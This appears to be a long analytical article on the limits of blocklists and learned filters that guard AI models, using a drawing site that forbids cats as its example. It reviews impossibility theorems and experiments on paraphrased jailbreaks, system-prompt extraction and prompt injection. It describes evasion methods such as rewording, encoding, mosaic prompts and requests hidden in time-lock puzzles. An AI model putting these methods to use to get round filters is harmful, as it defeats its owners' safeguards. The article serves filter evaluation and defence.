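Linguists have a rule of thumb for how the vocabulary of a collection of texts grows, known as Heaps' law:

*V*(*n*) = *K* · *n*^*β*.

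Here *n* is the total number of words in the collection, counting repeats, *V*(*n*) is the number of different words, and *K* and *β* are constants fitted to the collection. The exponent *β* is usually around 0.5, so four times as much text contains about twice as many different words. Cambridge University Press' *Heaps' law* (2008), a textbook page, gives *K* = 44 and *β* = 0.49 for a large collection of Reuters news stories. For the first 1,000,020 words, the formula predicts 38,323 different words, and the actual number was 38,365.

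The formula also gives the chance that the next word is new, which is roughly the slope of the curve, *β* · *V*(*n*) / *n*. After a million words, this is 0.49 × 38,323 / 1,000,000, or about 1 in 53. After 100 million words, it is about 1 in 560. The chance keeps falling but never reaches zero.

This also makes it impractical to allow only words that have already appeared on the site. If the site's vocabulary grew like that of the news stories, and new words were spread evenly, about 17 percent of ten-word requests would contain an unfamiliar word after the first million words, and nearly 2 percent still would after 100 million. Almost all of these requests would be harmless.

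Heaps' law is only an approximation. *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (Bochkarev, Lerner and Shevlyakova, 2016) fitted an exponent of 0.55 to English books, but found that a single power law described the data poorly and that the exponent fell as the collection grew. An earlier analysis of several languages, cited in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), found that vocabulary always grew more slowly than the text and that the exponent never rose.

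Nobody has seen vocabulary stop growing, though a falling exponent could mean that it eventually will. Gerlach and Altmann (2012), in *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages*, found no sign of a limit in Google Books data with more than 100 billion words. They counted about 4.3 million different English words, even after leaving out any that occurred fewer than 41 times. They then calculated how the growth curve would have looked if the total vocabulary were exactly that size, or 2, 5, 10 or 100 times larger. The differences were negligible next to the ordinary fluctuations in the data. They concluded that the vocabulary is infinite for practical purposes, although the alphabet and the length of words must eventually limit it.

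*Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) explains why a vocabulary can have a limit that no one reaches. The number of distinct words stops growing only when the collection is long enough to contain even the rarest one. If that word appears once in a trillion words, the vocabulary will still look unlimited in a collection of a billion.

Heaps' law applies to words in general, and most new words are names, misspellings or technical terms unrelated to cats. It therefore doesn't give the number of new words for cats per year, which may be small. It does imply that an owner can't finish a list of words, because people will keep using words that weren't in any text the owner consulted.

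### Theoretical limits

Some researchers have tried to prove that filtering must fail. Their results apply to filters far more sophisticated than blocklists, but each result depends on assumptions that don't always hold.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the text itself ("contains no word from this list"), from semantic rules, which concern what the text means ("doesn't ask for a cat"). A program can check a syntactic rule perfectly, but most blocklists are used as a substitute for a semantic one.

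Their first argument is that no program can enforce every semantic rule perfectly. It relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs. For example, a user could ask the drawing site to run a program and draw whatever animal it names. That program could be any program *Q* with its output hidden and a last line added that prints "cat". The request is then for a cat if *Q* eventually finishes, but not if *Q* runs forever. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any program *Q* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

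The proof assumes programs with unlimited time and memory, which real computers don't have. Glukhov and colleagues admit that the theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that judging programs is hard anyway. The drawing site can also avoid the problem by refusing to run programs, and it would lose little by doing so, but a coding assistant couldn't do the same.

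The paper's second argument does work for texts of limited length, but it concerns a model's answers rather than users' requests. Suppose the rules permit text *a* and forbid text *b*. A user can tell the model to apply a reversible rule that swaps *a* and *b* and changes nothing else. The model will then print *a* when its real answer is *b*, and the user can swap it back. A filter that sees *a* can't distinguish a real *a* from a disguised *b*. The same is true of every other pair of texts, so a filter that must never let disguised content through has to permit everything or nothing.

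The argument assumes that the model can carry out any such rule, that the user knows how to reverse it, and that a disguised text is as bad as the original. The first assumption was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes with such instructions. A swap also requires the user to already know *b*, and so have no reason to ask for it, which is why Glukhov and colleagues suggest encryption as the realistic version. The third assumption makes sense for secret or dangerous information, which is just as useful after decoding, but makes little sense for the drawing site, because a picture of a cat scrambled beyond recognition doesn't show a cat.

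The argument most relevant to blocklists is that a user can combine permitted parts into a forbidden whole. If a filter blocks pictures of cats, a child could ask for a whiskered face in one conversation, a striped body in another and a long tail in a third, then print the pictures and glue them together. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests mosaic prompts and argue that they get past any filter, syntactic or semantic, that judges each text separately. Even a filter that allows only two different answers lets a user extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, with one answer standing for 0 and the other for 1.

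This also has limits, because the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, and sometimes that knowledge is most of what the filter was meant to withhold. For example, a user who requests a forbidden text one letter at a time must already know the text, so the output reveals nothing new. The bit-by-bit method avoids this problem, but it works only if the model follows elaborate instructions exactly and the input filter lets those instructions through.

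Glukhov and colleagues also describe a design that does give guarantees, in which the system accepts only texts from a small approved set. The drawing site could replace its text box with two menus, one of 200 animals and one of 50 places. The owner could then check all 10,000 possible requests and confirm that none is for a cat. But children could no longer ask for a giraffe on a bicycle unless someone had added bicycles to a menu. A site that lets people write freely therefore has to accept that its blocklist won't cover every phrasing.

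### Filters with less computing power than the model

A learned filter can recognize many descriptions that a list would miss. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that even a good learned filter can leave gaps when it does much less computation than the model it guards. Filters usually do much less, because one as large as the model would be slow and expensive.

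The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A toy version starts with the number 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 at each step. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, and the last one is the solution. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get 2⁴ = 16. Cryptographers believe that with very large numbers and millions of squarings, anyone without the factors has to do the steps one after another, so extra computers don't help.

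In the proof, the sender locks a forbidden request inside such a puzzle. A string of digits would look suspicious, so the sender writes an innocent-looking prompt and uses the digits to make its random choices, such as which of several suitable words comes next. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

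The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the digits. Ball and colleagues prove that for any such source of innocent prompts there is *some* model that a faster filter can't protect, and they build one that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. They concede that its behavior is contrived, but argue that an outside filter ought to work whatever model is behind it, so one counterexample refutes a general guarantee. That is a fair reply to someone who claims such a guarantee, but it doesn't tell the drawing site's owner whether their own model has the weakness.

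Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as holding for every filter-based system, whatever the technology. But the theorem on requests doesn't cover filters with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about filters on a model's answers, which covers even filters more powerful than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognize. They note that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. The drawing site is close to the easy case, because a program can check each finished picture for a cat however the child worded the request, although it has to be good at spotting cats.

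A blocklist does almost no computation, so it is an extreme case of the gap the theorem describes. It also fails for much simpler reasons, as the *kitten* example showed. The theorem is more relevant to an owner who plans to replace the list with a small learned filter and stop testing.

### Finite but effectively unbounded

The argument from Rice's theorem fails for real systems because they limit the length of their input, and an alphabet has a fixed number of characters. The set of possible requests is therefore finite, and in principle somebody could mark each one as allowed or forbidden.

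Even if a filter limits the length of requests, there are too many possible texts to list. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰ texts of exactly 100 characters, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴³, compared with around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of these texts are gibberish, but the filter's owner would still need a way to find the meaningful ones, which is the original problem of finding every phrasing. Even a complete list would fail on requests like "Draw a button asleep on a sofa", which need a different verdict depending on what earlier messages said "button" stands for.

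A blocklist's bypasses are *effectively unbounded* if their number is finite but any list the owner could write and maintain would either miss some of them or block more harmless text than the owner can accept. When a filter is meant to block certain meanings in free text, the ways to describe something without naming it are enough to make its bypasses effectively unbounded.

The definition counts every bypass that exists, however rarely people use it. Most children who want a cat will type *cat*, so a short list may well stop nearly all of their requests even though billions of unusual phrasings would still get past it. The owner needs data to determine how much each new entry helps and how much a test run has missed.

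### What the model understands

The only real limit on the phrasings that matter is that the system behind the filter must be able to interpret them. "Tynna lun o gath", Welsh for "Draw a picture of a cat", gets past an English blocklist, but it is useless if the image model can't interpret Welsh. The same goes for a private code that nobody has defined for the model, or a spelling so mangled that the model draws the wrong thing.

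A usable bypass is a phrasing that the list fails to match but the model can interpret well enough to draw a cat. If the owner installs a better model and leaves the list alone, the list protects the site less well, because the new model can interpret more of the phrasings the list misses. An old image model might have needed the word *cat* or something close to it. A newer one may be able to interpret Welsh, a riddle, or a reference to the animal that the musical with the song "Memory" is about.

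The theorem about disguised answers in *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) requires a model that can follow arbitrary instructions for transforming text. Glukhov and colleagues also argue that the risk grows as models get better at this or gain tools that do it for them, and they note that GPT-4 could already encrypt its answers.

In a small experiment on the difference between a filter and a model, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, sent 1,097 prompts designed to get around safety measures to Llama Guard 2, a learned filter with 8 billion parameters. It let 34 percent through in plain text and between 66 and 88 percent when the prompts were encoded in various simple ways. Another filter, ShieldGemma, already let 79 percent through in plain text. Most encodings raised that by less than 13 percentage points, and one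 slightly lowered it. These figures show only that the prompts passed the filters. As evidence of whether a leading model would decode and answer them, the paper gives just two examples, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same bypasses would be useless with a model too weak to decode the prompts.

A better model doesn't necessarily make the whole site less safe. If it understands that a riddle is about a cat, it may also recognize that the site's instructions forbid cats, and refuse. The owner could even use a second copy of the model as the filter. The filter would then understand as much as the model does, but running both would take roughly twice the computation. Neither of these improves the blocklist, though. A phrasing that the owner dismissed last year because the model drew a cot may produce a cat after the next upgrade, so failed attempts are worth keeping along with successful ones.

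## How often rewording gets past filters in experiments

A blocklist that can't cover every phrasing may still stop most of the rewordings that people try. Researchers have measured how often rewording works against several filters and models, and their figures range from about 1 percent to 99 percent. Besides testing different filters, the experiments started from different requests, produced the rewordings in different ways, and counted different things as getting through.

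### What a sound experiment needs

Research on ordinary fuzzing has had similar problems. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzers and found problems in the experiments of every one. They then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL with AFLFast, a modified version, and test whether such problems can change a result.

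Fuzzers make random choices, so two runs of the same fuzzer give different results. On one target program, a single AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found around 800. Over 30 runs each, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so comparing only those two runs would have led to choosing the wrong fuzzer. Results also depended on the seed file. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in that program when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small valid one.

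The other big problem was counting bugs. In another program, the fuzzers had found 57,142 crashing inputs that were "unique" by AFL's rule for telling crashes apart. Klees and colleagues ran all of these inputs on later versions of the program and found that nine bug fixes accounted for nearly all of them.

"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" recommends comparing against a baseline, repeating the experiment, using statistical tests, trying several sets of seeds, and counting distinct bugs rather than failing inputs. For a filter, the natural baseline is how often the original wording passes, because without it a tester can't tell how much rewording helped. A gap in the blocklist is the equivalent of a distinct bug. "Draw a kitten on a sofa" and "Draw a kitten on a couch" are two bypasses, but adding "kitten" to the list stops both. Filter tests also need to check that the rewording kept the original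 meaning, which isn't necessary when a fuzzer looks for crashes.

### Eight regular expressions and 300 paraphrases

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, by Alexandre Maiorano, contains the most direct measurement of a blocklist. The blocklist has eight regular expressions for well-known attacks on chatbots, and a small test server returns a fixed refusal whenever one matches. Maiorano had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase each of 60 attack messages five times, which gave 300 variants.

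The seeds cover five kinds of attack, but the list targets only two. The first is jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its rules. The second is requests to reveal the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model gets from its owner.

| Kind of attack | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 | 5 of 100 |
| Requests for the system prompt | 2 of 8 | 0 of 40 |
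| Three kinds the list doesn't target | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 |
| All | 6 of 60 | 5 of 300 |

The list let through 295 of the 300 paraphrases (98 percent), but it also let through 54 of the 60 originals (90 percent), so most of the paraphrases' pass rate isn't due to rewording. Leaving out the three kinds of attack that the list doesn't target isolates the effect of rewording a little better. Of the remaining prompts, 22 of 28 originals (79 percent) and 135 of 140 paraphrases (96 percent) got through. The paraphrase figure still includes rewordings of the 22 originals that had already passed.

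A better figure is the bypass rate for blocked seeds. The list blocked six seeds, which had 6 × 5 = 30 paraphrases between them. It blocked only five paraphrases in the whole experiment. Even if all five were among these 30,

*R*(blocked seeds) ≥ (30 − 5) / 30 = 83%.

All ten paraphrases of the two blocked requests for the system prompt got through, as did at least 15 of the 20 paraphrases of the four blocked jailbreaks. The overall rate is therefore at least 83 percent, and it could be as high as 100 percent if all five blocked paraphrases came from seeds that the list had originally let through.

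This calculation assumes that every paraphrase was still an attack. Maiorano checked the meaning of only 15 of the 300 by hand. Even if all 15 had kept their intent, up to 18 percent of the full set could have lost it, at the 95 percent confidence level. If that loss were spread evenly across the seeds, the 83 percent would fall to about 65. Lost meaning affects this result less than it did the one from Moshood and colleagues, because nearly every paraphrase passed, so harmless ones can't be much more common among the passes than in the whole set.

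A more serious limit is that Gemini had instructions to avoid the original message's trigger words, and the list consists largely of such words. The equivalent on the drawing site would be to ask a model to reword "Draw a cat" without using *cat*, then test the results against a list containing only *cat*. Nearly all of them would pass. The experiment is therefore relevant to an owner who expects people to use a language model to evade the list on purpose. It doesn't measure how often users who have never thought about the list would get past it by chance.

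The list is also very short. Amazon and Microsoft let customers store thousands of entries, and a paraphrase that avoids one listed word is more likely to contain another if the list has 5,000. On the other hand, one model wrote all the paraphrases from one set of instructions, without using the results of earlier attempts. Maiorano regards the drop as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, which is reasonable for a list this short.

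The sample is smaller than it looks, because the five paraphrases of one seed aren't five independent tests. If a request is hard to word without a listed term, it will be hard all five times. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of tests, *m* is the number per seed, and *ρ* measures how closely results for the same seed agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). Nobody has reported *ρ* for this experiment. If it were 0.5, the 30 paraphrases would carry as much information as 10 independent tests. If it were 1, they would carry as much as six.

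Maiorano's significance test treats all 300 paraphrases as independent. It gives a probability of 0.004 that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between 6 of 60 seeds blocked and 5 of 300 paraphrases blocked. But if all five blocked paraphrases came from one seed, a comparison by seed would be 6 of 60 against 1 of 60. The same test would then give a probability of about 0.11, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

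The choice of seeds also made a large difference, as it did for Klees and colleagues. In a separate test with a fixed set of 17 attacks, no jailbreak succeeded and no system prompt leaked when the list was in place, but the eight attacks of those two kinds closely resemble the list's own expressions. The same list caught only 6 of the 28 seeds in the larger, more varied set before any rewording, so the small test alone would have made the list look much more effective than it was.

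Maiorano also found and fixed two counting errors in earlier drafts. The program that sorted the replies looked for the words "I'm sorry", which one test server included in its ordinary answers. Two of the servers accepted only five requests per second, and the test sent messages faster than that, so the measured block rate on both was 98 percent or more. With a pause of 300 milliseconds between messages, the block rate fell to zero on the server that had no word list.

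A further test put the same list in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and blocked exactly as many attacks as the list alone. Maiorano cautiously concludes that the model's own refusals added nothing measurable. Even that may be too strong, because the counting program detected refusals by one fixed phrase and would have counted a refusal in other words as a pass.

### Lists and learned filters on the same prompts

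The best comparison of the two types of filter comes from image generation. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a keyword list and a learned text filter on three sets of 100 prompts for pornographic images, before and after a language model rewrote each prompt once.

| Prompt set | Keyword list: originals passed | Keyword list: rewritings passed | Learned filter: originals passed | Learned filter: rewritings passed |
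|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-56k | 31% | 90% | 10% | 24% |
| Civitai | 9% | 70% | 15% | 29% |
| ShortPrompt | 46% | 91% | 13% | 23% |

On the Civitai set, the list blocked more of the original prompts than the other filter did, but it let through more than twice as many of the rewritten ones. A test that used only original prompts would have ranked the list first.

The method used for Maiorano's results also gives a minimum bypass rate for blocked seeds here. In the NSFW-56k set, the list blocked 69 original prompts and passed 90 rewritings. At most 31 of those rewritings can belong to prompts that had already passed, so at least 59 of the 69 blocked prompts (86 percent) got through after rewording. The minimums for the other two sets are 67 and 83 percent. For the learned filter, the minimums across the three sets are 16, 16 and 11 percent. The true rates could be higher, but the list's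 figures are close to the 83 percent from the chatbot experiment, even though the lists, requests and rewriting models were all different.

In these rates, Jiang and colleagues counted every prompt that passed the filter, whether or not it produced the forbidden picture. Some of the rewritings may have been harmless, which would make all the rates after rewording too high. But harmless rewritings should mostly pass both filters, so they can't explain why the list let through so many more prompts than the learned filter.

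The learned filter's advantage shrank when the attacker could adapt. After Jiang and colleagues trained the rewriting model on its own successes and failures, the learned filter let through 70 to 83 percent of the rewritings, and the blocklist 97 to 100 percent. Repeated attempts also got more prompts through. In one test of the learned filter, 71 percent of prompts succeeded on the first attempt, 83 percent within two, 92 percent within four and 98 percent within ten. If every attempt had an independent 71 percent chance of success, those shares would have been 92 percent within two attempts and 99 percent within four. The measured shares are lower because some prompts were harder to get through than others, so variants of one seed can't be treated as independent.

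Word lists were already easier to get past than learned filters in 2023, when a program that kept changing a prompt until it got through needed an average of 2.26 queries against a word list and 19.65 against a text classifier. On the three sets of prompts used by Jiang and colleagues, the program averaged between 2.1 and 5.2 queries against the keyword list and between 5.6 and 10.5 against the learned filter.

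Blocklists sometimes catch reworded attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a test of a detector for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document for a model to read. The detector relied largely on regular expressions. It caught 22 of 30 paraphrased attacks and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 harmless documents. A language model had generated the documents from templates, and in the paper's own example the hidden instruction is still a plainly worded request for the system prompt. A list can catch paraphrases like that because they keep the words on it. The sample is also small, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 86 percent.

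Jiang and colleagues report no such figure for harmless prompts. This matters because a filter that blocks everything would have a bypass rate of zero. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports both kinds of error for several filters on the same texts, though without deliberate rewording:

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
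|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Public classifier from ProtectAI | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Small language model, trained for the task | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| The same model without that training | 11.6% | not compared here |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% |

The two best learned filters caught more attacks than the regular expressions and flagged fewer harmless texts, but another learned filter missed nearly every attack, and another flagged most of the harmless texts. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) found a similar spread. On 524 held-out texts, a very simple classifier that looks for short sequences of characters caught 96 percent of prompt injections, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a neural network with 22 million parameters, caught 44 percent. The simple classifier had an advantage because Corll had built its training data for this task. Even so, an owner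 can't assume that a learned filter will work well.

### How stable learned filters are

A blocklist always gives the same verdict on the same text, but a learned filter may not, which makes the effect of rewording harder to measure. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 learned filters that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given the user's request and what the agent has done so far. They reworded each of 58 requests in six ways in English (typing errors, four styles written by a language model, and one human paraphrase). As a placebo, they also made a version of each request in which only the spacing changed. One filter changed 12.7 percent of its verdicts in response to the placebo, and without it a tester would have attributed those changes to the rewording.

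With this noise subtracted, rewording had a small effect. No general-purpose model changed its verdicts by more than 1.4 percentage points, although one filter built specifically for agents changed by 3.5. Only one of the 19 missed significantly more attacks under any English rewording, and it caught 1.3 points fewer. Translation had a larger effect. A small model caught 7.4 points fewer attacks when the request was in Amharic.

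Demirkiran and Ernstberger checked their rewordings with unusual care. Two other models judged whether each new version still asked for the same task, and a person read all the English, German, French and Turkish versions. But the researchers reworded only the user's request and left the agent's actions, including the unsafe ones, unchanged. The best filter gave the same verdicts even when it didn't receive the request. The result therefore supports the claim that changing the wording around an attack doesn't easily change a learned filter's verdict, but it doesn't measure how often a reworded attack gets through.

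In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase its own answers, then gave the originals and the paraphrases to six learned filters. Among the answers that a filter had confidently rated unsafe, between 36 and 75 percent had at least one paraphrase that the filter rated safe.

An "at least one" figure like this rises with the number of attempts, so it is hard to compare with a rate per test. Several of the percentages also fit very small counts, such as 5 of 14 or 17 of 32, so they may be based on only a few unsafe answers per filter. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the original meaning. These filters seem to have been less stable than the ones in the agent experiment, but the headline figures, which differ by a factor of ten or more, exaggerate the difference.

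Learned filters, unlike lists, can also be trained to resist rewording. Pinneri and Louizos trained the filters to give all the paraphrases of an answer similar scores. Afterward, among answers that the filters had confidently rated unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict for an average of about 10 percent with the three larger filters and 7 percent with the three smaller ones.

A prompt that gets past one filter may still be stopped by another defense. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a program replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 known jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds, so that they would no longer resemble the entries in a store of known attacks. This worked for 232 prompts, or 16.1 percent. Of these, 48 also got past a model that checked the input, and 20 (1.4 percent of the original 1,440) made the target model misbehave. Without rewording, 4.9 percent of the prompts had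 succeeded.

The reworded attacks did worse overall than the originals. *GuardrailAgent* attributes this to the rewording, which made prompts look less like known attacks but also removed some of what made them effective. Another reason is that the program stopped as soon as a prompt got past the store, without checking whether it would get past anything else. A search aimed at the whole system might do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a list's bypass rate as the failure rate of the service behind it.

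### A filter that passed nearly everything

The highest rate for a learned filter comes from Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken*, published in March 2026. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems and advertises them in the article. The researchers generated 100 variants of each of four questions about how to build weapons, then sent them to three language models and one learned filter. For each question, the filter labeled 97 to 99 of the 100 variants as harmless. One model gave forbidden information in response to between 1 and 4 variants per question, another to between 20 and 75, and the third to between 5 and 90.

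The fuzzer mostly added material around the forbidden keyword, such as common phrases unrelated to the question. One of its six mutations repeated the keyword, and only one removed anything, a single word chosen at random. On the drawing site, the fuzzer might produce "Has anyone draw a cat do you think cat", which the pattern `\bcats?\b` would block. A list containing the four keywords would probably have blocked most of the variants that the learned filter let through, so this result is not good evidence that rewording gets past filters in general, or lists in particular.

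The 97 to 99 percent isn't a proper bypass rate for the learned filter either. For the three models, Unit 42 counted a success only if the answer contained information about the weapon's ingredients, but for the filter it counted any variant labeled harmless, without checking that the variant still asked for anything. After up to 50 random changes, some variants may have been gibberish, which a filter can reasonably let through. The results also don't include how the filter labeled the four original questions, and if it labeled those harmless too, the mutations made no difference.

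This experiment has the weakest design of those described here by Klees and colleagues' standard. It has no baseline for the filter, no repeated runs and no statistical test, and it uses only four seeds. The choice of seed clearly mattered, because 90 variants of one question worked on a model but only 5 variants of another worked on the same model. The other experiments do better on some of these points, but none of those with lists included a count of distinct gaps. It is therefore unclear whether stopping the 25 or more paraphrases that got past Maiorano's list would have taken 25 new entries or only three.

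The table gives the main result of each experiment that reworded its texts. "Passed" means that the filter let the text through.

| Study | Filter | Tests | Rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* | List of eight regular expressions | 30 paraphrases of six blocked seeds | At least 83% passed | Paraphraser had orders to avoid trigger words |
| Jiang and colleagues | Keyword list | 300 prompts, one rewriting each | 70–91% passed | No check that each rewriting kept its meaning |
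| Jiang and colleagues | Learned text filter | 300 prompts, one rewriting each | 23–29% passed; 70–83% after training the rewriter | No check that each rewriting kept its meaning |
| *Beyond Pattern Matching* | Mostly regular expressions | 30 paraphrased attacks | 27% passed | Small sample made from templates |
| *GuardrailAgent* | Store of known attacks, then a model | 1,440 reworded attacks | 16.1% passed the store, 3.3% passed both | Search aimed only at the store |
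| Demirkiran and Ernstberger | 19 learned filters for agents | Six English rewordings of 58 requests | Verdicts changed by at most 1.4 points beyond noise for general models, 3.5 for specialized ones | Unsafe actions stayed the same |
| Pinneri and Louizos | Six learned filters | Paraphrases of answers rated confidently unsafe | 36–75% of answers had at least one that passed | Depends on the number of paraphrases per answer |
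| Unit 42 | One learned filter | 400 variants of four questions | 97–99% passed | No baseline and no check on meaning |

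## What repairing the list achieves

An owner can repair the list in rounds by running the fuzzer, adding patterns for the confirmed bypasses, and running it again on the new list. On the drawing site, the first run might lead the owner to add `\bkittens?\b`. The second might find *tabby* and *feline*, and the third *moggy*. After a few more rounds, most of the bypasses it finds will be descriptions that contain no word worth adding to the list.

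Each run needs fresh variants. Resending the old bypasses checks that the new patterns work, but the list will block nearly all of them because the owner wrote the patterns to match them. Repairs to learned filters need the same caution. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new learned filter for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That is a good result against that technique, but it doesn't show how well the filter blocks techniques that nobody had found yet.

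### Returns from a longer list

Zipf's law, a rule of thumb about word frequencies, gives a rough idea of how much each round of repair helps. In its simplest form, with an exponent of 1, the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common one, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Suppose children ask for cats in a million different phrasings that follow this law, and each entry on the list stops one phrasing. If the owner lists the *k* most common phrasings, the share of requests that the list stops is

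*C*(*k*) = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000).

The bottom sum is about 14.39.

| Entries, most common first | Share of ordinary requests stopped | Share of all phrasings stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 10% |

Every tenfold increase in the list's size adds 16 percentage points. Adding 100 entries, a week's work, gains about 0.7 points on a list of 1,000 but only 0.07 on a list of 10,000.

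The example is pessimistic because a good pattern stops many phrasings at once. The result also depends heavily on the exponent, and with an exponent of 2, the first 1,000 phrasings would make up 99.9 percent of requests. The example also assumes that the owner adds the most common phrasings first, which is optimistic because a fuzzer finds phrasings in whatever order its mutations produce them. Blocking 1,000 phrasings picked at random from the million would stop only 0.1 percent of ordinary requests on average. Before adding new patterns, the owner should therefore search the site's logs to see how often real users send anything that matches them.

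The middle column describes children who word their requests in the usual ways and give up when the site blocks them. Someone trying to get past the list can pick from the phrasings it doesn't contain. If they choose at random among all million phrasings, a list of 10,000 entries stops them 1 percent of the time. Even an attacker who words requests exactly as ordinary users do gets through 32 percent of the time, so five independent attempts give an 85 percent chance of at least one success. They can then reuse or share the phrasing that worked until the owner notices. The list's 68 percent is therefore a fair measure of protection against casual requests, but it greatly overstates protection against deliberate ones.

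### Normalization and approximate matching

One entry covers more phrasings if the filter first converts every text to a standard form, a step known as normalization. If *n*(*x*) is the converted text, the rule becomes

block(*x*) = 1 if at least one pattern in *L* matches *n*(*x*), and 0 otherwise.

The easiest conversion changes capitals to lowercase, so that `\bcats?\b` also catches *Cat* and *CAT*. This rarely does harm, although it will block "Draw a CAT scanner".

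Look-alike characters take more work to catch. The Cyrillic letter *а* looks just like the Latin *a* but has a different code, so a blocked word spelled with it won't match the list. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, includes a conversion that turns decorative forms, such as extra-wide letters, into ordinary ones. It doesn't change the Cyrillic letter, because that is a real letter in another alphabet. The filter therefore needs a separate table of look-alike characters. It should apply this table to a copy of the text and keep the original, because any Russian words on the list have to be matched in their proper spelling.

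Spacing is harder to normalize safely. Deleting every space turns "c a t" into *cat*, but it also turns "Draw a magic attic" into "drawamagicattic", which also contains *cat*. Joining only runs of single letters avoids this.

A stemmer is a program that cuts the endings off words, so that *kitty* and *kitties* become the same string and need only one entry. But the widely used Porter stemmer also mistakenly reduces *universe* and *university* to the same stem, so a list that bans either word would also block the other.

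Approximate matching handles misspellings. The edit distance between two words is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. A filter that allows a distance of 1 from *kitten* catches *kiten*, but it also blocks a child's request for a picture of a mitten. The problem is worse for short words, since *hat*, *bat*, *car* and *coat* are all one edit from *cat*. A sensible compromise is to require exact matches for short words, allow one edit for long ones, and keep a list of exceptions for words like *mitten*.

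These methods recover listed words whose form has been changed, so they don't help with a description that contains no listed word, such as "Draw the animal that drinks milk from a saucer and always lands on its feet". Normalization leaves its words unchanged, and none of them is within one edit of a word for a cat. Allowing two edits would block the sentence, but only because common words such as *a* and *that* are two edits from *cat*, so the filter would also block nearly every other request.

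### The arithmetic of overblocking

Forbidden requests are usually rare, so even a small error rate on harmless messages can outweigh everything a filter catches. Suppose a million messages reach the drawing site and 100 of them break the rule. The list catches half of the 100 and wrongly stops 0.5 percent of the rest:

- forbidden messages stopped: 100 × 0.5 = 50;
- harmless messages stopped: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000;
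- harmless share of everything stopped: 5,000 / 5,050 ≈ 99%.

Catching all 100 forbidden messages would lower the harmless share of blocked messages only to 98 percent. To lower it to 50 percent while still catching 50 forbidden messages, the owner would have to cut the error rate from 0.5 percent to 0.005 percent, or one harmless message in 20,000.

Late in the repair cycle, a new entry can easily do more harm than good. In the Zipf example, the 10,000th most common phrasing accounts for about 7 in every million requests for a cat. If 100 in every million messages are such requests, an entry for that phrasing catches about one forbidden message in every 1.4 billion messages. If it also stops one harmless message in every 100 million, which no owner would notice in testing, it stops about 14 harmless messages for each forbidden one.

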